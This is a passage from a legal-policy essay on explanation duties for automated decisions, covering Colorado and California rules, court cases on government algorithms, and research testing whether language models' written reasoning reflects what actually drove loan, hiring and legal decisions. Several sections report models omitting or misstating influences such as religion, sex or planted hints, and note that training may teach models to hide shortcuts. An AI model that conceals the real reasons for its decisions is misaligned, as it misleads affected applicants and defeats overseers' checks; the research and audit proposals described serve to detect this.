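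Article 86 also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. After *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, it may mainly benefit people whose cases a human decided with the help of software.

### Colorado and California

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The new act, signed on May 14, 2026, covers decisions about loans, jobs, housing, insurance, education, health care and public benefits, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). From January 1, 2027, a company or public body must explain the software's role within 30 days of an unfavorable decision. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the new act dropped the earlier law's mandatory risk-management programs and impact assessments. Without them, the act relies more on what companies tell people after a refusal.

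The state's attorney general has to fill in the details before the start date. His August 2026 draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), requires specific principal reasons, as US credit law does. "Credit score and length of employment" would be specific enough, but "internal standards" would not. In other ways the draft requires more than credit law does. If a principal reason is a risk score, the company must disclose the score and the personal data behind it. If it inferred something about the person, it must identify the inference. It must also disclose any fact that led to an automatic refusal.

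The draft also has a clearer rule on opaque models than the federal circulars did. A company would break the law if it could not accurately explain the principal reasons why its software influenced an unfavorable decision. Lenders could comply more easily, because a federal credit notice would satisfy the duty to explain the refusal if it also included instructions for getting more information, correcting the applicant's data and requesting human review. Nadia could therefore still receive the vague reason "length of employment", but she would have new ways to respond.

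A company owes an explanation only if its software "materially influenced" the decision, meaning the output was more than a trivial factor and affected the outcome. This is close to asking whether the output was an operative reason. In a revised draft of October 2026, the attorney general proposed presuming material influence if the decision-maker reviewed the output and the decision was consistent with it. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this confuses correlation with causation, since a trained loan officer might independently reach the same conclusion as the software.

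Crenshaw is right that agreement does not prove influence. But Nadia cannot find out what the loan officer would have done without the score, and the lender can. It could have officers decide a random sample of applications without seeing the scores, then compare their refusals with those of officers who saw them. The draft already lets companies rebut the presumption with evidence from the time of the decision, such as proof that someone independently reviewed substantial information. A rebuttable presumption seems fairer than leaving applicants to prove something only the company can test.

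The Chamber also opposes disclosing the scores, arguing that applicants could use them to work out a company's model and commit fraud. This objection is stronger against telling applicants exactly what would change the result than against giving them a single score. An applicant who learns that 12 months in a job earns extra points might lie about her start date, but learning that she scored 51 would help her much less. The risk also depends on whether the lender can verify the facts, as it usually can with debts on a credit report. Consumer groups pressed for stronger rules at the same stage, according to the privacy organization EPIC.

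Colorado residents will depend heavily on the attorney general to enforce the act, because it gives them no new right to sue. Until 2030, he must give a company 60 days to fix any fixable violation before taking it to court. He has said he will focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", according to Crenshaw. If the studies of police stops are a guide, companies that expect no consequences for weak explanations may put little effort into them. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI might delay the act, but on November 20 Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave January 1 as the start date.

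California's rules start on the same day but cover fewer decisions, because they apply only when a business uses software without meaningful human involvement. To count as involved, a person must understand the output, analyze it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A business can therefore avoid the rules by adding a reviewer, but this is an improvement only if the reviewer actually does the analysis. New York's police supervisors, for example, rejected almost none of the stops they reviewed.

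Zweifel-Keegan explains that where the rules apply, a consumer can ask how the software processed her information, what output it produced and how the business used it. The business must generally also let her opt out beforehand or appeal to someone who can overturn the decision. Nadia may not have these rights, because California's privacy act exempts personal data that federal financial privacy law already covers, which includes much of what a bank holds on its borrowers.

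### Algorithms in government decisions

Public bodies that use software to make decisions usually still have a legal duty to give reasons. In applying that duty, courts have often required information about the whole system, because people could not effectively challenge an individual decision without it.

In the Netherlands, officials used a program called AERIUS to calculate how much nitrogen new farms and other projects would deposit on protected nature areas. Environmental groups challenged permits that relied on it. In 2017 the Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, held that the authorities had to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the calculations without waiting for a request. Otherwise the program would be a black box to the challengers, putting them at a disadvantage against the government in court.

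Italy's Council of State went further in 2019, in cases about software that assigned teachers to schools across the country. Some teachers received posts far from home that they had not asked for, while lower-ranked colleagues got the places they wanted. In April the court held that the teachers and the judges had to be able to understand the rule the software applied. The ministry had to express that rule in ordinary legal language, so publishing the code would not be enough. In December the court added that someone must be able to check the software's result and reject it.

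American courts have dealt with similar problems through the constitutional right to due process, which requires fair procedures before the government takes away a job or benefit. Houston's school district used students' test results to score its teachers and could dismiss those who scored badly. A private company calculated the scores and kept its method secret, even from the district. In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers' due process claim go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores that nobody could verify.

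In 2016 a New York state judge set aside a teacher's evaluation score as arbitrary, partly because the state could not adequately explain why it had dropped. Sheri Lederman, who taught on Long Island, had received a growth score, which compared her students' progress with that of similar students. It fell from 14 out of 20 to 1 in a single year, although her students' test results had barely changed. Lederman knew how the state calculated the score but could not make sense of her result, and a general description of the formula was not enough to defend it.

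Disabled people in Idaho and Arkansas challenged software that reduced their care. Idaho had cut the care budgets of adults with developmental disabilities without telling them the specific reasons, and at first it refused to disclose its budget formula, calling it a trade secret. Federal courts ordered better notices. When the claimants' experts examined the formula, they found that the state had discarded most of its historical records because of errors. In 2016 a judge held that the method was too unreliable to satisfy due process.

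In Arkansas, software replaced nurses' judgement about how many hours of home care people needed. A lawsuit revealed that the software had mishandled cerebral palsy, generally giving people with the condition too few hours. State courts blocked the system, but because the state had adopted it without properly notifying the public. The case is therefore better evidence of what people can discover in a lawsuit than of what a duty to explain each decision can achieve.

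A letter to one of these Arkansas patients could truthfully have stated that the software assigned fewer hours because of the answers in her assessment, but she would have had no way to see that the software had misread her condition. Lawyers and experts found the error by examining how the software treated many people. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, suggests that an agency that cannot explain every decision should publish stable principles for the whole system, send short letters of reasons in serious cases and offer a second look. In Arkansas, published principles might have described how the state intended the system to work, and the mistake would have gone unnoticed unless someone could also test the software.

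## Tests of the reasons AI models give

The Arkansas experts had to find one error in one program, but researchers can test a language model, an AI system that produces text, on any decision they like. They can submit the same file thousands of times with one fact changed, and the earlier files don't affect the model's later answers. Many models also write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Unlike an official's letter, which is usually written after the decision, a chain of thought comes first and looks like a record of how the model decided. Paired tests show that it often leaves out something that changed the answer.

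### A paired test on a thousand loan files

Suppose a bank uses a model to approve or refuse loans, and a researcher wants to know whether it favors applicants who play golf. She makes two versions of each of 1,000 loan files, identical except that one includes a sentence saying that the applicant plays golf. The model gives the same answer to both versions in 910 pairs. It approves only the version that mentions golf in 60 pairs, and only the other version in 30. Mentioning golf therefore raises the approval rate by (60 − 30) ÷ 1,000, or 3 percentage points.

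Models usually choose their words partly at random, so they may decide even an identical file differently on two occasions. If golf made no difference, the 90 flipped pairs should split about evenly. *McNemar's test* measures how far they depart from an even split. With *b* flips in one direction and *c* in the other, the statistic is:

(*b* − *c*)² ÷ (*b* + *c*) = (60 − 30)² ÷ (60 + 30) = 10

Chance alone would produce a value this high less than twice in a thousand tests. That is strong evidence if golf was the only factor she tested. If she tested 50, she should set a stricter standard, because some are likely to look important by luck. A common correction divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests. The threshold here would then be 0.1%, and the golf result would narrowly miss it.

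She then reads the model's reasoning in the 90 flipped pairs and finds golf mentioned in nine. Many of the other 81 flips were random, so the model did not necessarily omit a real influence in all of them. But random flips should roughly cancel out, so golf probably accounts for at least the surplus of 30. Even if all nine mentions fall among those 30, the model left golf out of its reasoning for the other 21 decisions that depended on it.

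### Factors missing from the reasoning

In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues automated this kind of test and ran it on seven models, using 1,336 résumés, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. A language model read 30 files from each set and suggested factors that might affect the decisions, so the researchers did not have to guess them. Models also wrote and checked the paired versions. This check eliminated 42% of the suggested factors because their paired versions also differed in other ways.

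The researchers reported a factor only if it passed McNemar's test at the stricter threshold and the reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the flipped pairs. Repeating a fact from the file did not count as citing it.

All seven models had at least one such factor. Most of the factors concerned sex or ethnicity, and all of these effects favored women or minorities. In hiring, for example, five models favored female candidates and five favored candidates with names or affiliations associated with Black Americans. Some factors were less expected. Two models were more likely to approve loan applications written in a formal tone, and one preferred job candidates who spoke Spanish, although the job did not require it. The effects were small, between about 1.5 and 6 percentage points.

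One model, Claude Sonnet 4, approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the file gave the applicant a minority religion. Two versions of one file gave an applicant called Miguel Garcia identical finances. The model refused one version, treating his debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem, and approved the other, reasoning that his creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. It did not cite religion either time. Neither explanation looks suspicious on its own, and the inconsistency shows only when the two are compared. The male students who chose a construction manager similarly valued education less because a woman had more of it.

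The reasoning cited religion in 12.4% of the flipped pairs. As with golf, some of those flips were random, but the published figures allow a rough estimate of how often the reasoning left out a real influence. An effect of 3.7 points over 2,500 applications is a surplus of about 93 approvals. The reported significance level and McNemar's formula imply that about 350 pairs flipped, so the reasoning cited religion in about 43 of them. Even if all 43 were among the 93, the reasoning left out religion in roughly half of the decisions that religion changed, and the true share is probably higher.

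The résumés came from an earlier hiring study by Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025), who chose to test race and gender. According to Arcuschin and colleagues, the earlier study found gaps of 6 to 12 points that the models' reasoning did not reveal. Karvonen and Marks also found that the models' internal representations of race and gender drove the effects, which makes it less likely that the gaps came from an accidental difference in wording between the paired résumés.

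To check their method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to favor certain applicants and either state the preference in its reasoning or hide it. The method caught 34 of the 40 hidden preferences and did not flag any of the 40 open ones. It relies on another model to judge whether the reasoning cites a factor, and that model agreed with human readers 84% of the time. When they disagreed, the judging model had mostly found citations where the readers found none, so the method probably misses some omissions.

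A model's explanation can mention a factor and still misstate its influence. Grok 4.1 Fast discussed applicants' backgrounds far more than the other models. It mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In admissions cases it sometimes treated an applicant's background as a point in their favor, but in loan cases it called such facts "irrelevant to financial underwriting". The method counts that denial as a mention and drops the factor. It would therefore miss a model that called race irrelevant but was still influenced by it, even though a false denial is worse than not mentioning race at all.

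These results do not show that models generally favor women. All the résumés were for a software engineering job, and the preference might differ for nurses or chief executives. The seven models also date from 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

### What counts as admitting to a hint

Another way to test faithfulness is to plant a hint. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%.

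*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) shows how much such figures depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young collected 10,276 cases in which 12 models had switched to a hinted answer, and classified them in three ways. A search for phrases such as "the professor suggested" found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of them. The share rose to 82.6% when a panel of three language models judged the cases that the search had missed. It was 69.7% when a single model judged whether the hint was a reason for the answer or only mentioned in passing.

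The overall figures conceal much larger differences between kinds of hint:

| Hint | Acknowledged, by phrase search and panel | Acknowledged, by single judge |
|---|---|---|
| Someone's opinion about the answer | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| An earlier answer that the model appears to have given | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| An answer in data attached to the question | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| An answer obtained without permission | 88.4% | 79.4% |
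| An answer visible in the grading code | 80.6% | 77.7% |

The methods disagree most on opinion cases, because a model can write that the professor favors B and then argue for B as if it had reached that answer independently. The phrase search counts this as an acknowledgement, but the single judge may not. The search and the panel both counted 883 opinion cases that the judge did not, and the judge counted two that neither of them did.

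Young does not say which method is right, but the stricter standard makes more sense for judging faithfulness. The model had switched to the hinted answer, so the hint very probably influenced its choice. Reasoning that mentions the professor but attributes the answer to something else misstates why the model chose it. Similarly, a manager who writes "I know the candidate is my nephew, but his experience is what counts" has mentioned the nephew without admitting that the relationship affected the decision.

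Model rankings also depend on the method. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 by phrase search and panel but seventh by the single judge, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.8% and 74.8% by these two methods, far above the 39% that Anthropic reported, though Anthropic used a different prompt and another version of the model. A regulator would need to fix the method before comparing two companies' figures or setting a minimum score. Even by the most generous method, almost 1,800 cases showed no acknowledgement.

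### Incomplete reasons and false ones

An explanation can be true but incomplete. Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests count every omission as unfaithful. A model runs many processes in parallel, and a written explanation has to compress them into a sequence of sentences, which inevitably leaves some out. On this view, a missing hint shows that the explanation is incomplete, and researchers need other tests to tell whether the rest is genuine.

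The first version of Zaman and Srivastava (2025) describes two such tests on three small models. One replaces the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changes, the reasoning must have contributed to it. The other makes the model unlearn a single step of its reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. For one of the models, at least half of the explanations that omitted a hint and were suitable for the second test contained a step that affected the answer.

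Their results show that a chain of thought often helps produce the answer, but it can still leave out what shaped the reasoning. In Garcia's case, the sentences about his debts may well have led the model to refuse him. If religion affected how much weight the debts got in those sentences, it affected the decision through the explanation without appearing in it. Zaman and Srivastava found this pattern, with part of an unmentioned hint's influence on the answer passing through the written reasoning. People do something similar when the conclusion they are moving toward changes how strong the arguments look to them.

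They also tested whether models omit hints because their explanations are too short. They had each model answer the same question many times and calculated the chance that at least one of 16 explanations would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance was close to 90% for one model and below 50% for the other two. The chance rose with more attempts, which they take as a sign that many single explanations are merely incomplete.

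The 90% figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because it is based on 16 explanations and a rejected applicant gets only one letter. If each explanation has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 will mention it is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89%. More attempts made little difference when the hint was in data attached to the question or was a mark beside the suggested answer. Zaman and Srivastava accept that those omissions look like genuine unfaithfulness, and in the 2026 version they state that they do not claim every chain of thought is faithful.

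The distinction between incomplete and false reasons matters to a researcher deciding whether to trust any of a model's reasoning, but it matters less to Garcia. If his letter cites only his debts, he cannot challenge the influence of religion, whether or not the debts also played a part.

Zaman and Srivastava also worry that developers who train models to pass hint tests will get models that mention hints more often without reporting more accurately what influenced their answers. Training can also have the opposite effect, because a model penalized for admitting to shortcuts in its written reasoning may learn to hide them rather than stop using them.

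### The judges' cases, decided by models

Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o the war-crimes appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had given to federal judges, running each of the appeal's four versions 25 times. The model upheld the conviction about 22 percentage points less often when the precedent favored reversing it. Its decisions did not detectably depend on whether the defendant was the remorseful Horvat or the defiant Vuković. The judges had responded to the defendant but not to the precedent. Posner and Saran then counted what GPT-4o, the judges, and law students from a later experiment mentioned in their written reasons.

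| Mentioned in the reasons | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| The precedent | 99% | 61% | 63% |
| The statute | 76% | 34% | 46% |
| Policy | 0% | 16% | 63% |
| Any influence of the defendant's character | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last row shows why nobody can judge faithfulness by reading the reasons. Neither the judges nor GPT-4o mentioned the defendant's character, but it had affected only the judges' decisions. Three of the 31 judges also wrote reasons that pointed toward upholding the conviction and then reversed it, perhaps because they were short of time, while GPT-4o never made that mistake.

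GPT-4o cited the precedent in nearly every decision, but changing the precedent changed the outcome in only about 22 of 100. In most of the others, it would apparently have upheld the conviction whichever precedent it was given. A reader who assumed that the cited precedent decided the outcome would usually be wrong.

Some of Posner and Saran's variations give more cause for doubt. They told GPT-4o to decide Horvat's case, with a precedent against him, as a legal realist would. It still upheld the conviction every time, but now justified the result by referring to accountability and the realities of modern warfare. The verdict was the same under each of the five judicial philosophies they tried. The instruction changed the reasons but not the decision, much as a lawyer finds arguments for an outcome the client has already chosen.

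In another variation, Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o to act as a legal scholar and say whether the trial court was right. This time the defendant's character affected its answers, but its reasons still did not mention the defendant's character. Oddly, it agreed with the conviction more often when the defendant was sympathetic. Of the several prompts they tried, only this one produced such an effect, so the result may be due to chance.

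Posner and Saran also repeated the original test with newer models. Most resembled the students more than the judges, but a few responded to the defendant's character, in one case by treating the sympathetic man more harshly. They suggest that GPT-4o may have missed the cues about character because it was given summaries. This is doubtful, because the summaries replaced only the trial judgment and the precedent. The details about the two men were in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

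Posner and Saran's second study, *Silicon Formalism*, used the car accident case in which 61 federal judges had reached the legally correct result 52% of the time. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro each reached it in all 200 runs, and Posner and Saran found GPT-5's opinions clear and accurate. Older models were less dependable. GPT-4.1 always followed the looser legal standard and never followed the firm rule, perhaps because it always chose the law of the state where both parties lived.

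The study also suggests an unstated reason for the judges' rulings. They applied Nebraska law, which does not cap damages, in 69% of their decisions, though it was the correct choice in only 54%. The plaintiff had suffered terrible injuries, and the Kansas cap would have cut her award for pain, suffering and similar harm from $750,000 to $250,000. The judges may have thought this unjust, but most of their opinions did not discuss what the cap would cost her. The evidence is thin, because the 15-point difference amounts to about nine judges. Posner and Saran also doubt that all of these rulings were mistakes, since the looser standard arguably allowed a judge to choose either state's law.

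The tasks differ in how much freedom they leave, which helps explain why some models ignore a war criminal's remorse while others are swayed by a loan applicant's religion. The accident case has a legal answer that a careful reader can find, and a precedent settles the one disputed point of law in the war-crimes appeal. The loan model was given no limit for how much debt was too much, so it could give the same debt ratio more or less weight. The male students had the same freedom when they decided how much education should count.

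### Whether requiring reasons changes a model's decisions

Unlike these tests, six experiments by Katz and Zamir, covering about 50,000 decisions, compared models that had to give reasons with models that did not. They gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash cases in which a legal rule conflicted with fairness, and compared the models' decisions with those of laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. Requiring reasons had little effect on the models, although it did affect people.

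One likely explanation is that the models had little room to change. When Katz and Zamir told them to follow the law, they largely ignored fairness in both their decisions and their reasoning. When told to do justice, they disregarded the rules, whereas people weighed fairness against the rules. If a model already applies the rule in, say, 98 of 100 cases, a duty to give reasons can make it stricter in only two. The models' decisions were not completely fixed, since they became somewhat more flexible when asked to consider sympathy for a party or to predict what a judge would do.

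A model also lacks some of the motives that make a duty to give reasons work on people. The doctors who had to justify antibiotics cared what colleagues would think, and the New York officers feared their supervisors. A model has no career to protect, and a request for reasons does not by itself indicate that anyone will check them. A model could still benefit from the extra thought that writing requires, but only if it gives the reasons first, because models write text in order and an explanation written after the answer cannot improve it.

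There is some evidence that reasoning before deciding reduces bias. Arcuschin and colleagues found smaller effects in hiring than Karvonen and Marks had, which they note fits the earlier study's finding that a chain of thought made models less biased. Liu's Chinese judges likewise showed less dislike of a defendant when they wrote before deciding. But the remaining bias may still go unmentioned. On loan applications, QwQ-32B, which was trained to reason at length, showed the same number of unmentioned biases as a related model without that training. Decisions can therefore improve while the stated reasons remain misleading, as with Ben's stall licences.

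Katz and Zamir's result concerns whether a model gives reasons at all. Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026), in *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?*, tested whether the form of the reasons matters. They asked models to predict and justify the outcomes of 13 cases on freedom of assembly at the European Court of Human Rights. The models always had to give reasons, but the researchers varied the help they received:

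| What the model received besides the facts | Correct outcomes |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73% |
| The court's four steps of analysis, with the questions to answer at each | 75% |
| Relevant passages from the court's guide to its case law | 80% |
| A structured map of legal principles and past cases | 87% |
| An outline combining the passages and the map | 96% |

Making the models justify their decisions in the court's own format produced a gain of only two points, which could easily be due to chance. Giving them the relevant law helped much more. The law seems to have helped mainly by giving the models information, although Engel and colleagues had expected that legal doctrine might restrain a model as it is supposed to restrain a judge, by determining what the model must discuss.

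The table covers only 13 cases, and some of the models may have seen the judgments in training. GPT-5 also prepared the combined outlines for all the other models, so part of the gain from 87% to 96% may reflect its ability or its memory of the judgments. It was told to organize the material without predicting the result, but a good outline can still suggest an answer.

Engel and colleagues also scored the quality of the models' reasoning and found that better reasoning was only weakly associated with correct outcomes. Given one correct and one incorrect decision picked at random, the correct one would have the higher score about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A supervisor who approved or rejected a model's decisions based on the quality of its reasoning would therefore miss many of its mistakes.

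### True reasons that give bad advice

In Arunkumar's public housing example, the model gave the family one true reason for the refusal but left out a second, so the family would have been refused again if they had followed its advice. A simple paired test would not reveal the omission, because changing either fact alone would not change the decision.

Arunkumar avoided this problem by starting from the eligibility rules, which list every ground for refusal. His test works for benefits with published rules. There is no such list for a bank's model that considers debts, jobs and the tone of a written application, so a researcher would have to change the facts in combination and see which changes get the loan approved.

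## How to design an explanation duty for AI decisions

Lawmakers who want honest explanations of AI decisions can borrow rules that already apply to people, but two differences between models and people affect how well those rules will work.

Doctors could avoid justifying an antibiotic by not prescribing it, and judges sometimes change a ruling because they cannot write an opinion that supports it. A model can write a fluent, acceptable reason in seconds, so the effort of writing one deters nothing. Caputo welcomes easily produced letters because they could replace boilerplate with an account of the evidence a claimant still needs. But a detailed letter will no longer be a sign that anyone thought about the case.

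The other difference is that an agency can rerun a model's decision with one fact changed, which nobody can do with a judge. The agency can therefore test the reason given in a single letter, if it has kept the same version of the model and repeats the run enough times to account for random variation. The test has to use the model itself, whereas some popular explanation tools describe a simpler approximation of it. According to *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026), a tiny change in the input can make such a tool produce a very different explanation even when the decision stays the same, and a person who disputes the explanation is disputing only the approximation.

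### Applying legal rules for people to models

Under *Chenery*, an agency must defend a decision on the grounds it gave at the time. The same rule is useful when an agency decides with a model, since a lawyer could otherwise ask the model for a better reason a year later. The agency would have to save the reasons when it decides, along with the case file, the instructions and the model version.

Brandes lists ten questions that a decision record should answer, such as which rule applied and how to challenge the result, and describes software checks for such records. One check flags records created more than 24 hours after the decision, but a false record can pass every check. Brandes also examined 25 statements that online platforms had filed under EU law about restricting content or accounts. In 18 of them, the platform did not explain why the item fell under the rule it cited.

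Who writes the record also matters. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, imagines a firm that claims a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. The agent's log shows that a user clicked to confirm one email, but the separate server that issues the required permissions has no record of issuing one for that email. With only the agent's log, the firm could have pointed to the click as proof of approval. Digital signatures can show that nobody altered the log, but not that the agent recorded everything.

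Committing to criteria in advance removed the bias in Uhlmann and Cohen's hiring experiment. An agency can try the same with a model by giving it an exact debt limit. It can go further by using the model only to find facts and having ordinary software apply the rule. Anyone can then check how the rule was applied, but bias can move into the fact-finding, as when a committee marks Ruth's education down to a 7.

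A model update can also change the criteria without anyone announcing it. Caputo would require an agency to give notice and explain the expected impact if an update significantly changes its decisions, the factors behind them or the groups they affect. The agency would define in advance how large a change in approval rates counts as significant.

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, prefer models that people can follow directly, such as the points table that Nadia's lender used. They call after-the-fact explanations of opaque models "fool's gold" and accept that a simpler model may be less accurate. But a points table cannot read a doctor's letter, so an agency that needs such letters read may have to use an opaque model, at least to find the facts.

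Comparators are much easier to find when an AI makes the decision. Lena had to look for a real colleague whom Carl had treated differently, whereas an agency can invent a claimant who differs in one respect. The agency can also give the model a store of past decisions to follow, as *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes. This would make decisions more consistent, but it would also repeat old mistakes. Real claims are harder to compare because people word them differently. *Street-Level AI* (2025) cites research by Hosseini and Khanna in which language models divided goods differently depending on how the researchers phrased the request. So two people with the same bad back may get different answers because one describes it better.

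A law on AI decisions should list facts that must not change the result, such as religion, so that an auditor can change each one and see whether the decision changes. Deleting these facts from the file would not be enough, because a name or a school can reveal a person's religion. Washington State lists presumptively invalid reasons for striking jurors, but if an AI law only barred certain reasons from decision letters, a model could immediately generate another. Like Washington's rule, the auditor's test requires no finding that anyone lied.

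The power to overturn a decision also helps only if the reviewer uses it, and New York's police supervisors rarely did. But correcting a model can achieve more than correcting a person. Caputo points out that reversing one examiner's decision does little to change how thousands of other examiners decide, while correcting a shared model affects every later claim. A mistaken correction to the model therefore also does more harm. Abiri wants remedies to fix the rule as well as the individual result.

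### A benefits agency that uses a model to refuse claims

Suppose a language model decides the 50,000 disability claims an agency receives each year, including the rug inspector's. The numbers in this example are invented. A real legislature or regulator should set its own before anyone sees a test result, as Zhao recommends for any claim that others will have to check.

For each decision, the agency saves the file as the model received it, the instructions, the model version and settings, the grounds, the evidence for each ground and the name of the responsible official. The agency runs the model five times on each claim, and an examiner takes over if the answers differ, because chance should not determine who gets benefits. Each night the agency sends copies of the records to the state auditor, who compares them with the mail room's own list of decision letters and will see a letter without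 a record if the agency leaves out an awkward case.

The notice tells the rug inspector that a model refused his claim and lists every ground that was enough on its own to refuse it. It might read: "You can still do your old job, according to your doctor's report and your description of the work. We would have approved your claim if the job had involved frequent bending." It also explains how to correct a fact and have the model decide again, and how to ask for an examiner.

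Before sending the letter, the agency tests the stated reason by adding frequent bending to the job description and running the claim through the model again. If the model now approves the claim, the stated reason affected the decision. If the model still refuses it, perhaps because the claimant could do other light work, the letter has left out a reason.

This check would miss an influence that works through the stated ground. The model might read the same job description more harshly because the claimant's spelling is poor. So once a year the auditor runs paired tests on 10,000 claims for ten facts that should make no difference, including spelling. With ten facts, the corrected significance threshold is 0.5%, or a McNemar statistic of about 7.9. Suppose the model refuses 400 claims only in the badly spelled version and 280 only in the well-spelled one:

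(400 − 280)² ÷ (400 + 280) = 21.2

The result is well above the threshold. Poor spelling raises the refusal rate by 1.2 percentage points (120 ÷ 10,000), so if 10,000 real claimants a year spell badly, the model refuses about 120 more of them than it would if they spelled well.

A test on 2,000 claims would probably miss such an effect. If about 7% of pairs flip, it has roughly a one-in-eight chance of detecting a one-percentage-point difference, while a test on 10,000 claims has a more than four-in-five chance.

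Paired tests also miss errors that affect every version equally, like the Arkansas software's mistake about cerebral palsy. The auditor therefore has two examiners independently decide another sample of claims without seeing the model's answers. For each common condition, the auditor then checks whether the model disagrees with the examiners more often than they disagree with each other.

| What a check finds | What the agency must do |
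|---|---|
| The model's five answers to a claim differ | Have an examiner decide the claim |
| Changing the cited grounds does not reverse the refusal | Add the missing ground, or have an examiner decide |
| A fact on the auditor's list changes the refusal rate | Stop automatic refusals and reopen those affected |
| The model disagrees with examiners unusually often about one condition | Have examiners decide all claims involving it, and reopen past refusals |
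| The record of a refusal is missing | Presume that the refusal was wrong |

The last rule resembles one proposed in *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026), under which courts and regulators would draw conclusions against an organization that failed to keep the model version it used.

The agency corrects the spelling in every claim the model has refused since the last clean test and runs them through the model again. Examiners reconsider each claim that the model no longer refuses, and successful claimants receive back payments. Some results will change by chance, but it is fairer to reopen too many claims than to make each claimant prove that spelling decided theirs. Automatic refusals resume only after a corrected model passes the same tests.

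### Explanations for individuals or audits of the system

In *The Judicial Demand for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Deeks argues that judges should demand explanations of algorithms and decide case by case what explanation is sufficient. In a dispute about one person, a court could ask whether the result would have been different if that person were ten years older. In a dispute about a regulation, it might ask about the model's data and error rate. Deeks expects agencies to choose explainable systems early if they know that courts will ask for explanations. She also suggests that a court might defer less to an agency that bought an opaque model, because the agency would be relying on a company's expertise rather than its own.

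Cary Coglianese and David Lehr, whom Deeks discusses, are less worried because they think agencies can usually satisfy existing law by showing that an algorithm works as intended and serves a justified aim. Danielle Citron objects that courts cannot review rules they cannot see. The case-by-case approach also depends on someone suing, and few disability claimants do. A judge who sees only one letter and one file is also unlikely to discover that spelling affects the outcome.

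*The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) argues that knowing how a model works is not enough to judge whether it works fairly. People usually make that judgment by intuition, but organizations often value machine learning because it finds patterns that defy intuition. Selbst and Barocas would also require an account of how the developers built the model and why. Suppose the benefits agency had trained its model to predict which refusals would survive an appeal. The model might then refuse people who are too ill to appeal. The letters could pass the agency's reruns, and only the development records would show why the model was refusing these people.

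Caputo would rely mainly on audits because he thinks demanding explanations of AI decisions encourages agencies to tell persuasive stories about them. He would have each agency keep a "Model and System Dossier" that covers the model's purpose, data, errors, changes and responsible officials. If an independent auditor confirmed that the agency met set standards, courts would presume that the technical side of its decision was reasonable. A challenger could still win by identifying a specific flaw.

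Stewart objects that an audit does little for an individual. A woman who learns that a hiring system has a 3% disparity still cannot show that it treated her unfairly. He would let people rerun their own cases with changed facts, without seeing inside the model. In his example, a hiring system rejects Maria, who is 58, because she scored 0.42 and needed 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. She can then appeal, and the employer has to justify the difference.

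Stewart supports this idea with a survey of legal disputes about algorithms. In the 120 disputes that had ended, claimants succeeded in 101 of the 109 where they obtained at least some evidence about the system, and in one of the 11 where they obtained none. Where claimants had evidence, the quality of the organization's explanation made almost no difference to their success rate. Stewart accepts that this does not prove that access to evidence causes claimants to win, since those with strong cases may be more likely to obtain it. His method makes this alternative harder to rule out, because in borderline cases he counted claimants as having access if they could make specific, testable claims, which is easier for people with strong cases.

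Audits and individual reruns find different mistakes. The spelling effect is too small to prove by rerunning one claim, but an audit of 10,000 claims might never include the one that misdescribed the rug inspector's job. An agency that keeps the records needed for either check can do both at little extra cost.

In *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, Avery (2026) considers transparency a problem we can imagine solving, but asks whether law made by AI can have the authority of law made by people, even if the reasoning is just as good. Anyone who shares Mashaw's view that officials owe people reasons out of respect might similarly want a person to answer for a refusal, however accurate the model is.

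### Cost, trade secrets and gaming

The computing cost of the agency's paired tests is modest. Testing ten facts on 10,000 claims, with two versions in each pair and five runs of each version, takes a million runs a year. At an assumed five cents a run, that costs $50,000, or a dollar for each claim the agency receives. Labor may cost more, because someone has to check that each pair differs only in the intended fact, and examiners have to decide the claims in the comparison sample. Deeks notes that making a model explainable can be expensive and can reduce its accuracy. Paired tests don't reduce accuracy because they don't change the model. A town with 300 claims a year could not run a useful test on its own files, but several towns with the same model could share one.

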